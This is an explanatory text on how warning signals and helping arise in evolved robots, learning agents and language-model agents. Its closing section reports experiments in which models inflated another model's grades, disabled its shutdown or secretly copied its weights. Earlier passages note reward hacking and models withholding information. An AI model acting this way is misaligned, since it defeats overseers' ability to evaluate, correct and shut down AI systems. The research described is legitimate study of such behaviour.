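Noble and colleagues suggest approaching such disputes by building the simplest mechanism that produces the behaviour. If a simple mechanism works, the behaviour alone is not evidence of a more complex one. The simulation sets a lower bound on the machinery required, but the animal may use more. The approach follows Valentino Braitenberg, who argued in 1984 that observers tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they see only its behaviour.

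Noble and colleagues' own case is the putty-nosed monkey of Nigeria, whose males give "pyow" and "hack" calls. A sequence of pyows followed by hacks makes the group move away. Noble and colleagues found no evidence that callers take their audience into account, so a fixed or learned reaction could produce the calls. The listeners seem more sophisticated. If they hear hacks just after a tree has fallen, they glance up but then look towards the noise. The same animal might therefore call automatically but interpret calls in a more complex way.

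The 2007 robots' warnings are not evidence of an aim to help, because their 30 weights are enough to produce a light that keeps others away from poison. The robots would need only one more input to pass the first of the four tests, one that is 1 when another robot is near. Suppose this input and the poison input each have a weight of 0.6, and the red glow contributes −0.9. For a robot on the poison, the sum is then −0.3 when it is alone, which leaves the light off, and 0.3 when another robot is near, which turns it on.

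Even the loudspeaker results may have a simpler explanation than they seem to need. An input that fades like the robots' poison input, but much more slowly, could carry the effect of an alert hoo across 26 seconds and suppress the chimpanzee's own calls. A model would need further rules to explain why the chimpanzees kept looking towards the loudspeaker after a rest hoo but lost interest after an alert hoo. Each result that the simple mechanism can't reproduce shows that the chimpanzees' behaviour needs a more complex explanation.

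Noble and colleagues also propose using simulated evolution to select between simple and complex callers, with a small penalty for each additional ability. An earlier model by Noble, Todd and Tuci did this for rats, which learn what is safe to eat by smelling each other's breath. Under realistic assumptions about how common poisons were, a simpler strategy that did not distinguish sick companions from healthy ones was stable, although one might expect rats to do best by ignoring the breath of sick ones. Evolution may therefore leave an animal with a rule that looks crude even though a better one is possible.

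A robot could pass the four tests with a separate rule for each, and it could pass any fixed set of tests with enough rules. An agent with an aim could get the same results from one mechanism, by predicting the outcome of each available action and choosing the action with the best outcome. In Dennett's terms, the 2007 robots are "Darwinian" creatures, with fixed responses. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn from reward and punishment. "Popperian" creatures can try out an action in an internal model before carrying it out.

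### Winfield's robot and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a simple Popperian robot called A, a small wheeled machine with access to a simulation of itself, its surroundings and nearby robots. The simulation ran on a laptop, and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions. Every half second, A's program simulated about 30 possible actions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in that half second, or 10 seconds for each action.

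Winfield and colleagues explain the principle with a robot and a person walking towards a hole. The program rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
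| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If all actions are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it goes ahead to the right, although it could stay completely safe by standing still.

In the experiments, a second robot, H, stood in for the person. The hole was virtual, and only A could detect it. H drove straight ahead unless its sensors detected an obstacle. When A was alone, it steered round the hole to its destination every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path, which made H swerve away. A rescued H this way in every run, and then continued to its destination.

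A did much worse when two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, it saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both only 9 per cent of the time. A recalculated every half second without any memory of its previous choice, and when its predictions gave it no basis for choosing between the robots, it moved as if to save both and reached neither. It succeeded when small differences in the robots' starting positions and times made one robot's danger show up first. According to a *New Scientist* report quoted by Gizmodo, A spent so long "fretting over its decision" in 14 runs that both robots fell in, but nothing in the program corresponds to fretting. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but thought that such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

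A does better than the 2007 robots on the tests for a warning, although it has no light and rescues others by moving. It makes a detour only when another robot is in danger, and it returns to its route when H is safe or when it is too late to help. If something blocked one way of reaching H, A could choose another from its remaining actions. It would probably fail the test of whether the other robot already knows about the danger. A's model assumes H will keep going in a straight line, so A would start to rescue an H that had seen the hole and was about to turn. Winfield and colleagues say the model arguably gives A a very simple "theory of mind", but this description is generous, because the model predicts where H will go and contains nothing about what H knows or wants.

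A also succeeded partly because of a more direct rule. When the simulation predicted danger for another robot, the program gave higher values to actions that brought A closer to that robot. Winfield and colleagues say this was not strictly necessary but made A react much faster. The rule is closer to a fixed reaction than choosing purely by outcomes is, although A still had to predict the danger before the rule applied.

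In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that he does not claim A is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he calls it an "ethical zombie" because its programming, not choice, makes it behave ethically. This description is reasonable if ethical behaviour requires choice and an understanding of why rescuing others is good, but it leaves open whether A has an aim. A's program represents a possible future in which H falls into the hole, rates it as bad and selects actions that prevent it, even at some risk to A. The 2007 robots have nothing like this. A therefore comes closer to helping on purpose, even though people wrote its rules by hand and the 2007 robots' warnings evolved.

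## From evolved robots to agents that learn

Winfield's robot A followed human-written rules, and the Lausanne robots' weights changed only between generations. None of these robots could become more or less helpful while running, but agents that learn from experience can. If learning agents face the same gains and losses as the Lausanne robots, we might expect them to warn each other under the same conditions. Whether they do depends on how they learn and what they can notice about each other.

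### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1.

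A simple method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings. Suppose the estimate for warning starts at 0, and each warning earns a reward of 1 and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward. The estimate rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and approaches 1. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. More complex agents use a neural network instead of a table of estimates.

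Learning is harder when several agents learn at once. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, so an action that used to bring a reward may stop doing so because the others have changed. If the agents share a reward, it is also hard to tell whose action produced it.

The main parts of the robot experiments have counterparts in reinforcement learning:

| Robot experiments | Reinforcement learning |
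|---|---|
| Points in a trial | Reward |
| The controller's weights | The policy, often the weights of a neural network |
| Copying and mutating the best controllers | Adjusting the policy after each reward or batch of rewards |
| Colony-level selection | A team reward, the same for every agent |
| Individual-level selection | A separate reward for each agent |
| A colony of clones | Agents that share one network |

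A team reward has the same weakness as colony-level selection among unrelated robots, where the other nine robots got as much credit as the one that gave the warning. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, mention the "lazy agent" problem that can arise when designers simply maximise the joint reward. An agent with successful teammates is rewarded whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

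Agents that share a network behave alike in the same situation, as clones do, but they don't necessarily learn what clones would evolve. Suppose two such agents meet once, each receives only its own points, and one loses 1 point by giving a warning that earns the other 4. In the 2011 food-sharing experiment, a controller spread according to the points of all its copies, so this warning would count as a gain of 3. A standard learning algorithm instead credits each agent's reward to that agent's own actions. Because the agent that gave the warning lost 1 point, the algorithm makes warning less likely in both agents. It credits the other agent's 4 points to whatever that agent was doing at the time. To reproduce the incentives of a colony of clones, designers have to give the agents a shared reward as well as a shared network.

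### A warning game

Now suppose both agents can warn. A warning takes 1 point from the agent that gives it and adds 4 to the other's score. If both warn, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get nothing. But whatever the other agent does, each scores 1 point more by keeping quiet. An agent rewarded only with its own score therefore learns to keep quiet, although both would score more if both warned. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

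The designers could instead reward each agent with its own score plus s times the other's score. Giving a warning would then change an agent's reward by 4s − 1, so the agent would learn to warn when s is above 0.25.

| Weight on the other's score (s) | Change in reward from warning | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | To keep quiet |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | To keep quiet |
| 0.25 | 0 | No preference |
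| 0.5 | +1 | To warn |
| 1 (a team reward) | +3 | To warn |

For any cost c and benefit b, the condition is sb > c. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with s in place of relatedness.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, derive this condition and test it with Q-learning agents. The 64 agents each had a different artificial genotype, made up of six genes with two variants each. At every step, each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. Its reward was its own payoff plus h times its opponent's, where h is the proportion of genes on which the two matched. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for which h was greater than c/b. When they were rewarded only with their own payoff, they all learned to defect.

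In the warning game, where c/b is 0.25, this means an agent would warn any other that matched it on at least two of the six genes, or 56 of the other 63 agents.

The result is weaker evidence for Hamilton's rule than the food-sharing experiment. Waibel and colleagues gave robots no credit for points that went to their relatives, so sharing could spread only because related robots shared with each other. Rosseau and colleagues put the other agent's payoff into the reward, so simple algebra determined which action earned more. Their experiment showed that the agents could find that action.

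The weight s also differs from relatedness in that designers choose it, whereas biologists can measure relatedness. Designers can set s high between agents with nothing in common, or make it negative so that an agent gains from another's loss. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals and measures costs and benefits by their productivity. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this approach to safety, so that an agent may accept more risk to protect a more critical neighbour. These frameworks use the form of Hamilton's rule, but designers decide whether two machines count as related.

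The loss from helping differs too. With s set to 0.5, an agent that warns loses 1 point but gains 1 unit of reward, so helping is a loss in points but not in the reward that training increases. We can't settle the matter by counting offspring, because the agent has none, and biological altruism applies to it only by analogy. The reward doesn't establish psychological altruism either, because it is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy, and the trained agent may contain no representation of the other's good.

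### Thresholds in longer games

In most tasks, agents take hundreds of small steps whose effects appear later, rather than choosing between "warn" and "keep quiet". Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied games of this kind, each lasting 2,000 steps. Their agents kept a fixed share of their own reward and divided the rest equally among the others, and the study looked for a threshold in the share kept. In the warning game, agents sharing rewards this way would learn to warn if they kept less than 80 per cent, because at that share 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8.

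In one of the games, Clean Up, seven agents collect apples, which grow only if one of them leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In another, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if they leave some in each patch. Willis and colleagues first trained the agents to maximise their own rewards, then gradually reduced the share that each agent kept. In one seven-agent game, the total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 per cent and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. At 29 per cent, each other agent's score counted for about two-fifths as much as the agent's own. Nobody could calculate this threshold from a single cost and benefit, but the sharp rise suggests that longer games can have thresholds too.

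Wei and colleagues added fairness to a version of the same games. For two agents, they combine the rewards as

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight on the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values penalise inequality. For example, if α is 0.5 and ρ is −1, rewards of 4 and 4 give a value of 4, while rewards of 7 and 1 give only 1.75. These agents earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than agents trained on their own rewards. Wei and colleagues attribute the agents' contributions to the public good to the weight on others' rewards, and credit the preference for fairness with making the agents' behaviour mutual.

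### The case for generalising from the robots

The results with learning agents suggest that we can generalise from the Lausanne robots. The argument has four premises:

1. The robots' signalling came from their incentives and not from their simplicity.
2. Learning agents face the same incentives.
3. Training finds the behaviour that these incentives favour.
4. The behaviour persists outside training.

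If all four are true, we can use the costs, the benefits and the weight on others' scores to predict when a learning agent will warn others.

The 2007 experiment supports the premise about incentives. All four treatments used the same controller design and differed only in relatedness and the level of selection, yet different signalling evolved. But every controller was equally simple, so the experiment could not show what more capable agents would do under the same incentives.

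### Helping some partners and not others

The Lausanne robots could not tell their companions apart, so they could not warn some and ignore others. An agent that recognises its partners can follow a conditional strategy and help only some of them. Rosseau and colleagues' agents knew which opponent they were facing, though not its genotype, and learned a separate response to each one.

Such agents need not form teams. Rosseau and colleagues describe an agent A that shares 60 per cent of its genes with each of two others, B and C, which share only 20 per cent with each other. In the warning game, A would exchange warnings with both, but B and C would not warn each other. An observer who saw only A might conclude that these agents warn everyone.

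In a second experiment, Rosseau and colleagues removed the agents' ability to recognise opponents, so they had to treat all opponents alike. The 64 agents were placed in eight communities of eight, with one genotype per community. They cooperated more when they met mostly members of their own community, much as limited movement can favour altruism among animals. This setup is closer to that of the Lausanne robots.

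Memory also makes conditional strategies possible. Suppose that after each meeting there is a probability w that the same two agents will meet again, and that each warns until the other fails to. An agent that always warns scores 3 points per meeting, or 3/(1 − w) in total on average. One that keeps quiet gets 4 points the first time and nothing afterwards. Warning therefore pays when

3/(1 − w) > 4, or w > 0.25.

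Even an agent with s set to 0 can then gain by warning. The robots could not have evolved this strategy, because they had no memory of how their companions had behaved.

The first premise is therefore too simple, because some agents can use conditional strategies. The robots' incentives explain why the treatments had different results, but the robots were so simple that they could only warn everyone or no one. To predict what more capable agents will do, we also need to know what they can recognise and remember.

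### When agents can predict each other

Agents with the same scoring rules may still have different incentives if some of them can predict how others will respond. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied this with pairs of agents that divided up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent was given its own value for each type of item but not the other's. They took turns for four to ten rounds, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they failed to agree, neither got anything.

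The agents saw each other's proposals in some versions and could only exchange strings of symbols in others. The symbols had no meaning at first, and sending them didn't lower the sender's score or commit it to anything. Cao and colleagues rewarded "selfish" agents with their own score and "prosocial" agents with the sum of both scores, which corresponds to an s of 0 or 1 in the warning game. The results below are averages over 20 training runs. Joint reward is given as a proportion of the best possible total, and the last column shows how often a separate network, given the messages and the pool of items, could work out how much the second agent valued an item.

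| Agents | Joint reward without communication | Joint reward with free symbols | Second agent's values guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 81% |

The network guessed about 20 per cent correctly with no information, so the selfish agents' messages revealed almost nothing. Most of these messages were a single repeated symbol. Among prosocial agents, the second agent revealed its values and the first used them to make a better proposal. But prosocial agents did well even without communication, so most of their advantage came from the shared reward rather than the messages.

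These results fit the second premise, since common interest led to informative messages, as it did among the robots. But they don't show that selfish agents can never learn to communicate, because Cao and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. The researchers suspect that repeated games would give selfish agents more reason to send reliable messages. The researchers also tested only the two extreme weights, so we can't tell how much common interest informative messages require.

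In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. When a selfish agent went first and could see only proposals, it earned 0.81 of its maximum reward against prosocial partners if the community had one of them, and 0.82 if it had five. When the researchers gave each partner a name tag, the agent learned which partners it could exploit, and these rewards rose to 0.96 and 1.00.

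The same could happen in the warning game. An agent with s set to 0.5 would warn a partner with s set to 0, which would take the 4 points and never warn it in return. A selfish agent can gain from prosocial agents that are easy to recognise, an opportunity the Lausanne robots never had.

An agent can also be rewarded just for changing what others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such a reward in Cleanup and Harvest, earlier versions of the apple games above. They compared the probabilities of a listener's actions after the agent's actual behaviour, p, with the average probabilities over everything the agent might have done instead, q. The influence reward was

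Σ p ln(p/q).

Suppose a listener normally goes left half the time, but goes left 80 per cent of the time after a certain message. The sender's influence reward is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The reward is zero if the message doesn't change how often the listener goes left.

Groups trained with this reward collected significantly more apples than comparison groups in both games. In one example from Cleanup, an influencer moved only when pursuing an apple. When it moved, a second agent could infer an apple outside its own field of view. If we replace "evolved" with "learned" in Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, this movement is a signal. The influencer learned it because it affected others, and the others learned to respond because doing so led them to apples.

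To calculate its influence, an agent must work out what the others would have done if it had acted differently. At first, Jaques and colleagues gave the algorithm access to the other agents' policies. In a later experiment, each agent trained an internal model to predict the others' next actions and used that model to estimate its own influence. These agents also collected more apples than agents without the influence reward.

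The influence reward doesn't depend on whether the listener benefits, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others uncooperatively. They argue that this is less of a risk with messages than with actions, because a listener rewarded only for apples can learn to ignore unhelpful messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and starting points, agents influenced more by messages also collected more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations fit their argument but don't show that following messages caused the higher scores.

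The sender learned to send messages that others would act on, which is closer to Dawkins and Krebs's view of signalling as manipulation. Even when these messages help the listener, we can't infer that the sender learned to help. An agent that gives weight to others' scores might behave identically in the same game. We could tell the two agents apart by testing them where the most influential message harms the listener.

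### Whether training finds the behaviour

Even when signalling would earn more reward, an algorithm may not discover it, because sending and responding are each useless without the other. Training can also produce messages that look informative but have no effect on the agents that receive them.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements for communication. In positive signalling, an agent's messages relate to what it observes or does. In positive listening, messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents with partly conflicting interests on games in which both agents saw a new table of payoffs each round, exchanged messages without penalty and then acted.

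One agent's messages came to predict its next action, as if it were announcing its plans. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced each message with a random one before it reached the other agent. The relationship between the messages sent and the sender's actions was about as strong as before, at 0.198 compared with 0.202. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and about 0.69 means that the message fully reveals which of two actions the agent will take.

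This happened because the same internal units fed both the action and the message. When training separated situations that called for different actions, the messages automatically came to differ too. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the measure fell to 0.028. The 2007 robots had no shared internal units, so an accidental signal could not have arisen in the same way.

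Lowe and colleagues also changed individual messages and measured the effect on the receiver. The change made almost no difference in 89.3 per cent of games with two actions per agent and 99.9 per cent of games with eight. The receiver could already predict the other agent's action from the payoffs, so the message gave it little new information.

These messages are not signals under Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, since the agents did not learn to send them because of their effect. Intervening on messages is still a good test of whether agents communicate, including more capable agents, because a correlation alone can't show that an agent is listening. But *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening, which this test detects, a relatively weak demand and proposes a stricter version.

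An agent may also earn its reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Swarms can be rational* (Kaminka, 2025) describes 15 years of experiments, including an example of this. Kaminka defines a swarm as a group whose members can interact only with a few others nearby. The robots have to learn from what they can measure themselves, and a robot searching for objects cannot tell how many the whole swarm has collected.

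Kaminka's solution is to measure time. A robot is either working or avoiding a collision, and the swarm should do better if its members spend more time working. But a robot that maximised only its own working time might push past others and block the nest. Kaminka therefore subtracts an amount for the delay that the robot is assumed to have caused. If a second of work is worth 1 point and a second of avoidance costs 1, the reward is

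own working time − own avoidance time − 2 × the others' avoidance time.

The factor is 2 because a robot loses 1 point for each second of avoidance and also misses the point it could have earned by working.

Suppose two robots meet at the entrance to the nest, and 10 seconds pass before their next encounter.

| First robot's choice | First robot's avoidance time | Second robot's avoidance time | Reward without the deduction | Reward with the deduction |
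|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push ahead | 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 6 | −10 |
| Back off | 4 seconds | 1 second | 2 | 0 |

With the deduction, the robot learns to back off, although it loses 2 seconds of work by doing so. The swarm gains, because the two robots together work for 15 seconds instead of 10.

In practice the robots did not communicate and could not measure each other's avoidance time. Kaminka estimates the other robot's avoidance time from the robot's own average in earlier encounters. In this example, the deduction would then be the same whichever action the robot chose, and pushing ahead would again earn more. The approximation therefore loses some of the information that would help a robot learn to give way.

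Kaminka nonetheless reports that, in experiments with real and simulated robots, learning consistently gave better collective results than hand-tuned collision-avoidance methods. The robots learned only which avoidance method to use. In most experiments, physically identical robots settled on different methods, so the swarm did not behave like a colony of clones. Kaminka knows of no proof that a swarm trained this way will reach the best collective result, and the size of the errors from the estimates remains an open question.

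Sometimes the robots learned to move about while doing essentially nothing. This happened when the program for their main task was ineffective. The reward was meant to measure useful work, but it measured time spent outside collisions, whether or not the robots accomplished anything. A warning game could fail in the same way. If designers rewarded an agent whenever a companion left the poison, the agent might learn to lure companions onto the poison so it could warn them off again.

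The third premise therefore holds only if training discovers the behaviour and the reward depends on it closely enough that no easier behaviour earns as much. Rosseau and colleagues used games that met both conditions because each agent chose directly between cooperating and defecting, but they left richer environments to future work.

### New partners and new surroundings

An agent that learns to signal during training may still fail to communicate with a partner it has never met. In one of Cao and colleagues' communities, a prosocial agent learned to communicate with five partners, but each partner used the symbols differently. The correlations between how often different partners used particular pairs of symbols ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, so they had hardly any common code. A partner that moved to another pair of agents would probably not have understood their messages.

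The 2007 robots would have had a similar problem in a colony that had evolved under the same incentives but used blue light for the other object. Knowing the incentives may let us predict that agents will signal, but not what their signals will mean.

New partners can also change which behaviour benefits an agent. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents interacted repeatedly, so a sender that gave unreliable information would have lost its influence. In a single meeting, a sender would have no future influence to lose, and the researchers do not claim that its messages would stay honest.

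Changing the group size can have the same effect. Before introducing reward sharing, Willis and colleagues trained agents in Commons Harvest with increasing numbers of players. With two to four players, the agents left enough apples for the patches to regrow in all five training runs. With five to seven, they picked the patches bare and the total reward collapsed. The rules for apples had not changed, but each agent now bore a smaller part of the loss from picking too many.

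Whether a behaviour lasts also depends on whether the agent keeps learning. Suppose an agent has learned to warn with s set to 0.5, so that its estimated reward for each warning is 1. If its designers then reward it only for its own score, each warning brings a reward of −1. With the learning rule used earlier, the estimate falls below zero after seven more warnings. If keeping quiet brings a reward of 0, the agent will then usually keep quiet.

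If the designers had stopped the agent's learning instead, it would have kept giving warnings. Its policy would have been as fixed as the weights of a robot from 2007, and it might have continued to warn even after its warnings stopped helping anyone.

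## Helping and coordination among language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model also usually runs with fixed weights, but it can change its behaviour in response to what it reads. The model is a neural network much larger than a robot's controller. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, then use examples and rewards to train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when a program passes it messages and carries out the actions it writes, such as running code or replying to another agent. Such an agent can read that another agent lacks a document, describe what the other agent needs it for, and estimate what it would give up by sending it.

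One objection to calling the robots' signalling altruistic is that their controllers did not represent any other robot's good. This objection does not apply to a language model that can describe another's interests and act on the description. The model may still have no desire to serve those interests, just as a con artist can describe a victim's needs accurately without wanting to meet them. Learning from human text also creates a difficulty that did not arise with the robots. People have written a great deal about loyal friends and selfless colleagues, and a model trained to continue such text may produce helpful words and actions because they fit the context.

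It is also less clear what an agent loses by helping. In most experiments, an agent's points have no effect on whether anyone copies or retrains its model, so losing points is not like losing offspring. It counts as a loss only within the game or task the researchers set. Such help fits economists' behavioural definition of altruism better than the biological one, and it does not establish the agent's motive.

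### Shared resources and common funds

Early experiments tested whether agents would restrain themselves for the sake of a group. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents draw on a shared resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents, all running the same model, that decide how much to take in each of three scenarios. They succeed as a group if they never exhaust the resource.

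Suppose that a stock of 100 units doubles after each harvest, up to a limit of 100. The five agents can then each take 10 units, 50 in total, without reducing the next month's stock. An agent that takes 15 gains 5 units now, but all five share the later loss.

Only the largest and most powerful models sustained the resource, and even the best survived in fewer than 54 per cent of cases. Piatti and colleagues found that communication between the agents was key to success. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount also made the groups more sustainable. The reminder supplied only a fact about consequences and no new reason to care about the others, so some of the failures were probably due to poor foresight rather than selfishness.

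In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had to give something up to help others. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. If all seven agents belong to one fund, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to every member. The contributor therefore loses 0.77 of a token, and the other six gain 1.37 between them. Under the condition from the warning game, sb > c, an agent would contribute if it valued a token for another agent at more than 0.77/1.37, or about 0.56, of a token for itself.

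The researchers explained the rules in the prompts but did not suggest a goal. The agents could not talk to each other, and their identifiers changed every round, so no agent could return a favour to a particular partner. Each agent could choose between a fund with sanctions and one without. In the fund with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away from that member.

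Four of the models answered without extended reasoning. The others were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers tested one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
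| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69.3% |

People in the earlier experiment on which the game was based contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. The models without extended reasoning almost always rewarded rather than punished, except for GPT-4o-mini, which punished half as often as it rewarded.

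The models without extended reasoning contributed more, but they also differed from the reasoning models in size and training. Within o3-mini, the average contribution rose with reasoning effort, contrary to what the paper's title suggests, although there were also more free riders at high effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may even impair it, but the evidence that it impairs cooperation comes mainly from comparing different models. A high contribution doesn't prove altruism, because an agent in the fund with sanctions may contribute to avoid losing three tokens to a punishment.

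### Help that costs nothing

In a public-goods game, a selfish agent has an incentive to keep its tokens. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten agents running the same model held different pieces of information, and each always had two tasks that required four pieces apiece. Agents could ask each other for the pieces they lacked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue. An agent that gave any weight to others' revenue should therefore have sent whatever they asked for.

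Yadav and colleagues set the ceiling with a simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and promptly submitted each task. It completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why models fell short of this, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the agents still had to decide, among other things, whether to answer. When a program answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

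| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

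OpenAI's o3 did nearly as well as the ideal program when others' answers were guaranteed, so it could do the tasks, but it completed few of them when its agents had to answer each other. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. This is less certain for o3-mini, which answered 94.6 per cent of requests when nothing was automated. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many requests poorly.

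When senders earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to about 100. Instructions that spelled out the best procedure, including sending whatever others requested, raised it from 34 to about 63. The same instructions roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

These studies conflict on whether more capable models cooperate more. In GovSim, only the most powerful models succeeded, but in the public-goods game, the reasoning models mostly gave less. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between performance and a general measure of capability (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), but with eight models they could have detected only a strong one. Differences between the tasks partly explain the conflict. Sustaining a resource requires foresight, which better models are likely to have, whereas contributing to a fund also requires a willingness to lose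 tokens. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the most capable models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Models that protect other models

In April 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that language models sometimes disobey instructions in order to protect another model. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model had a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent's work or clearing a server that held the other agent's weights. Song told Fortune, in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), that the prompts did not mention protecting the other agent. The models learned of the other agent's situation from documents in the simulated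 workplace.

All seven models sometimes protected another model by inflating its grades, interfering with its shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. According to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet's *„Nem hajtom végre ezt a parancsot”* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a familiar model in 99.7 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro secretly moved the other model's data in 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly and called the deletion unethical.

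Help depended strongly on the relationship described in the documents. The Russian portal Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения* reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered in about 15 per cent of cases when the other model was not a partner and nearly always when it was an ally. Real concern for friends could produce this pattern, but so could continuing a story in which a reader would expect friends to be loyal.

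The protectors also gave up little. They failed at their assigned job, but the reports mention no other penalty, so they disobeyed on another's behalf without clearly sacrificing anything. News Anyway's *AI Models Are Now Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* (2026) quotes Potter as saying that the team never claimed the models had a true motivation to preserve their peers. The article is a weak source because its stated author is Anthropic's model Claude, but the caveat fits the experiment.

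*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) set out to measure something closer to psychological altruism. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions may benefit or harm others, for those others' own sake. The study tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent regard, followed by Kimi K3. For example, Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress. It helped more when helping took less away from its other work, when the recipient was a larger model, and when the recipient expressed more distress. Both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured models of their own family.

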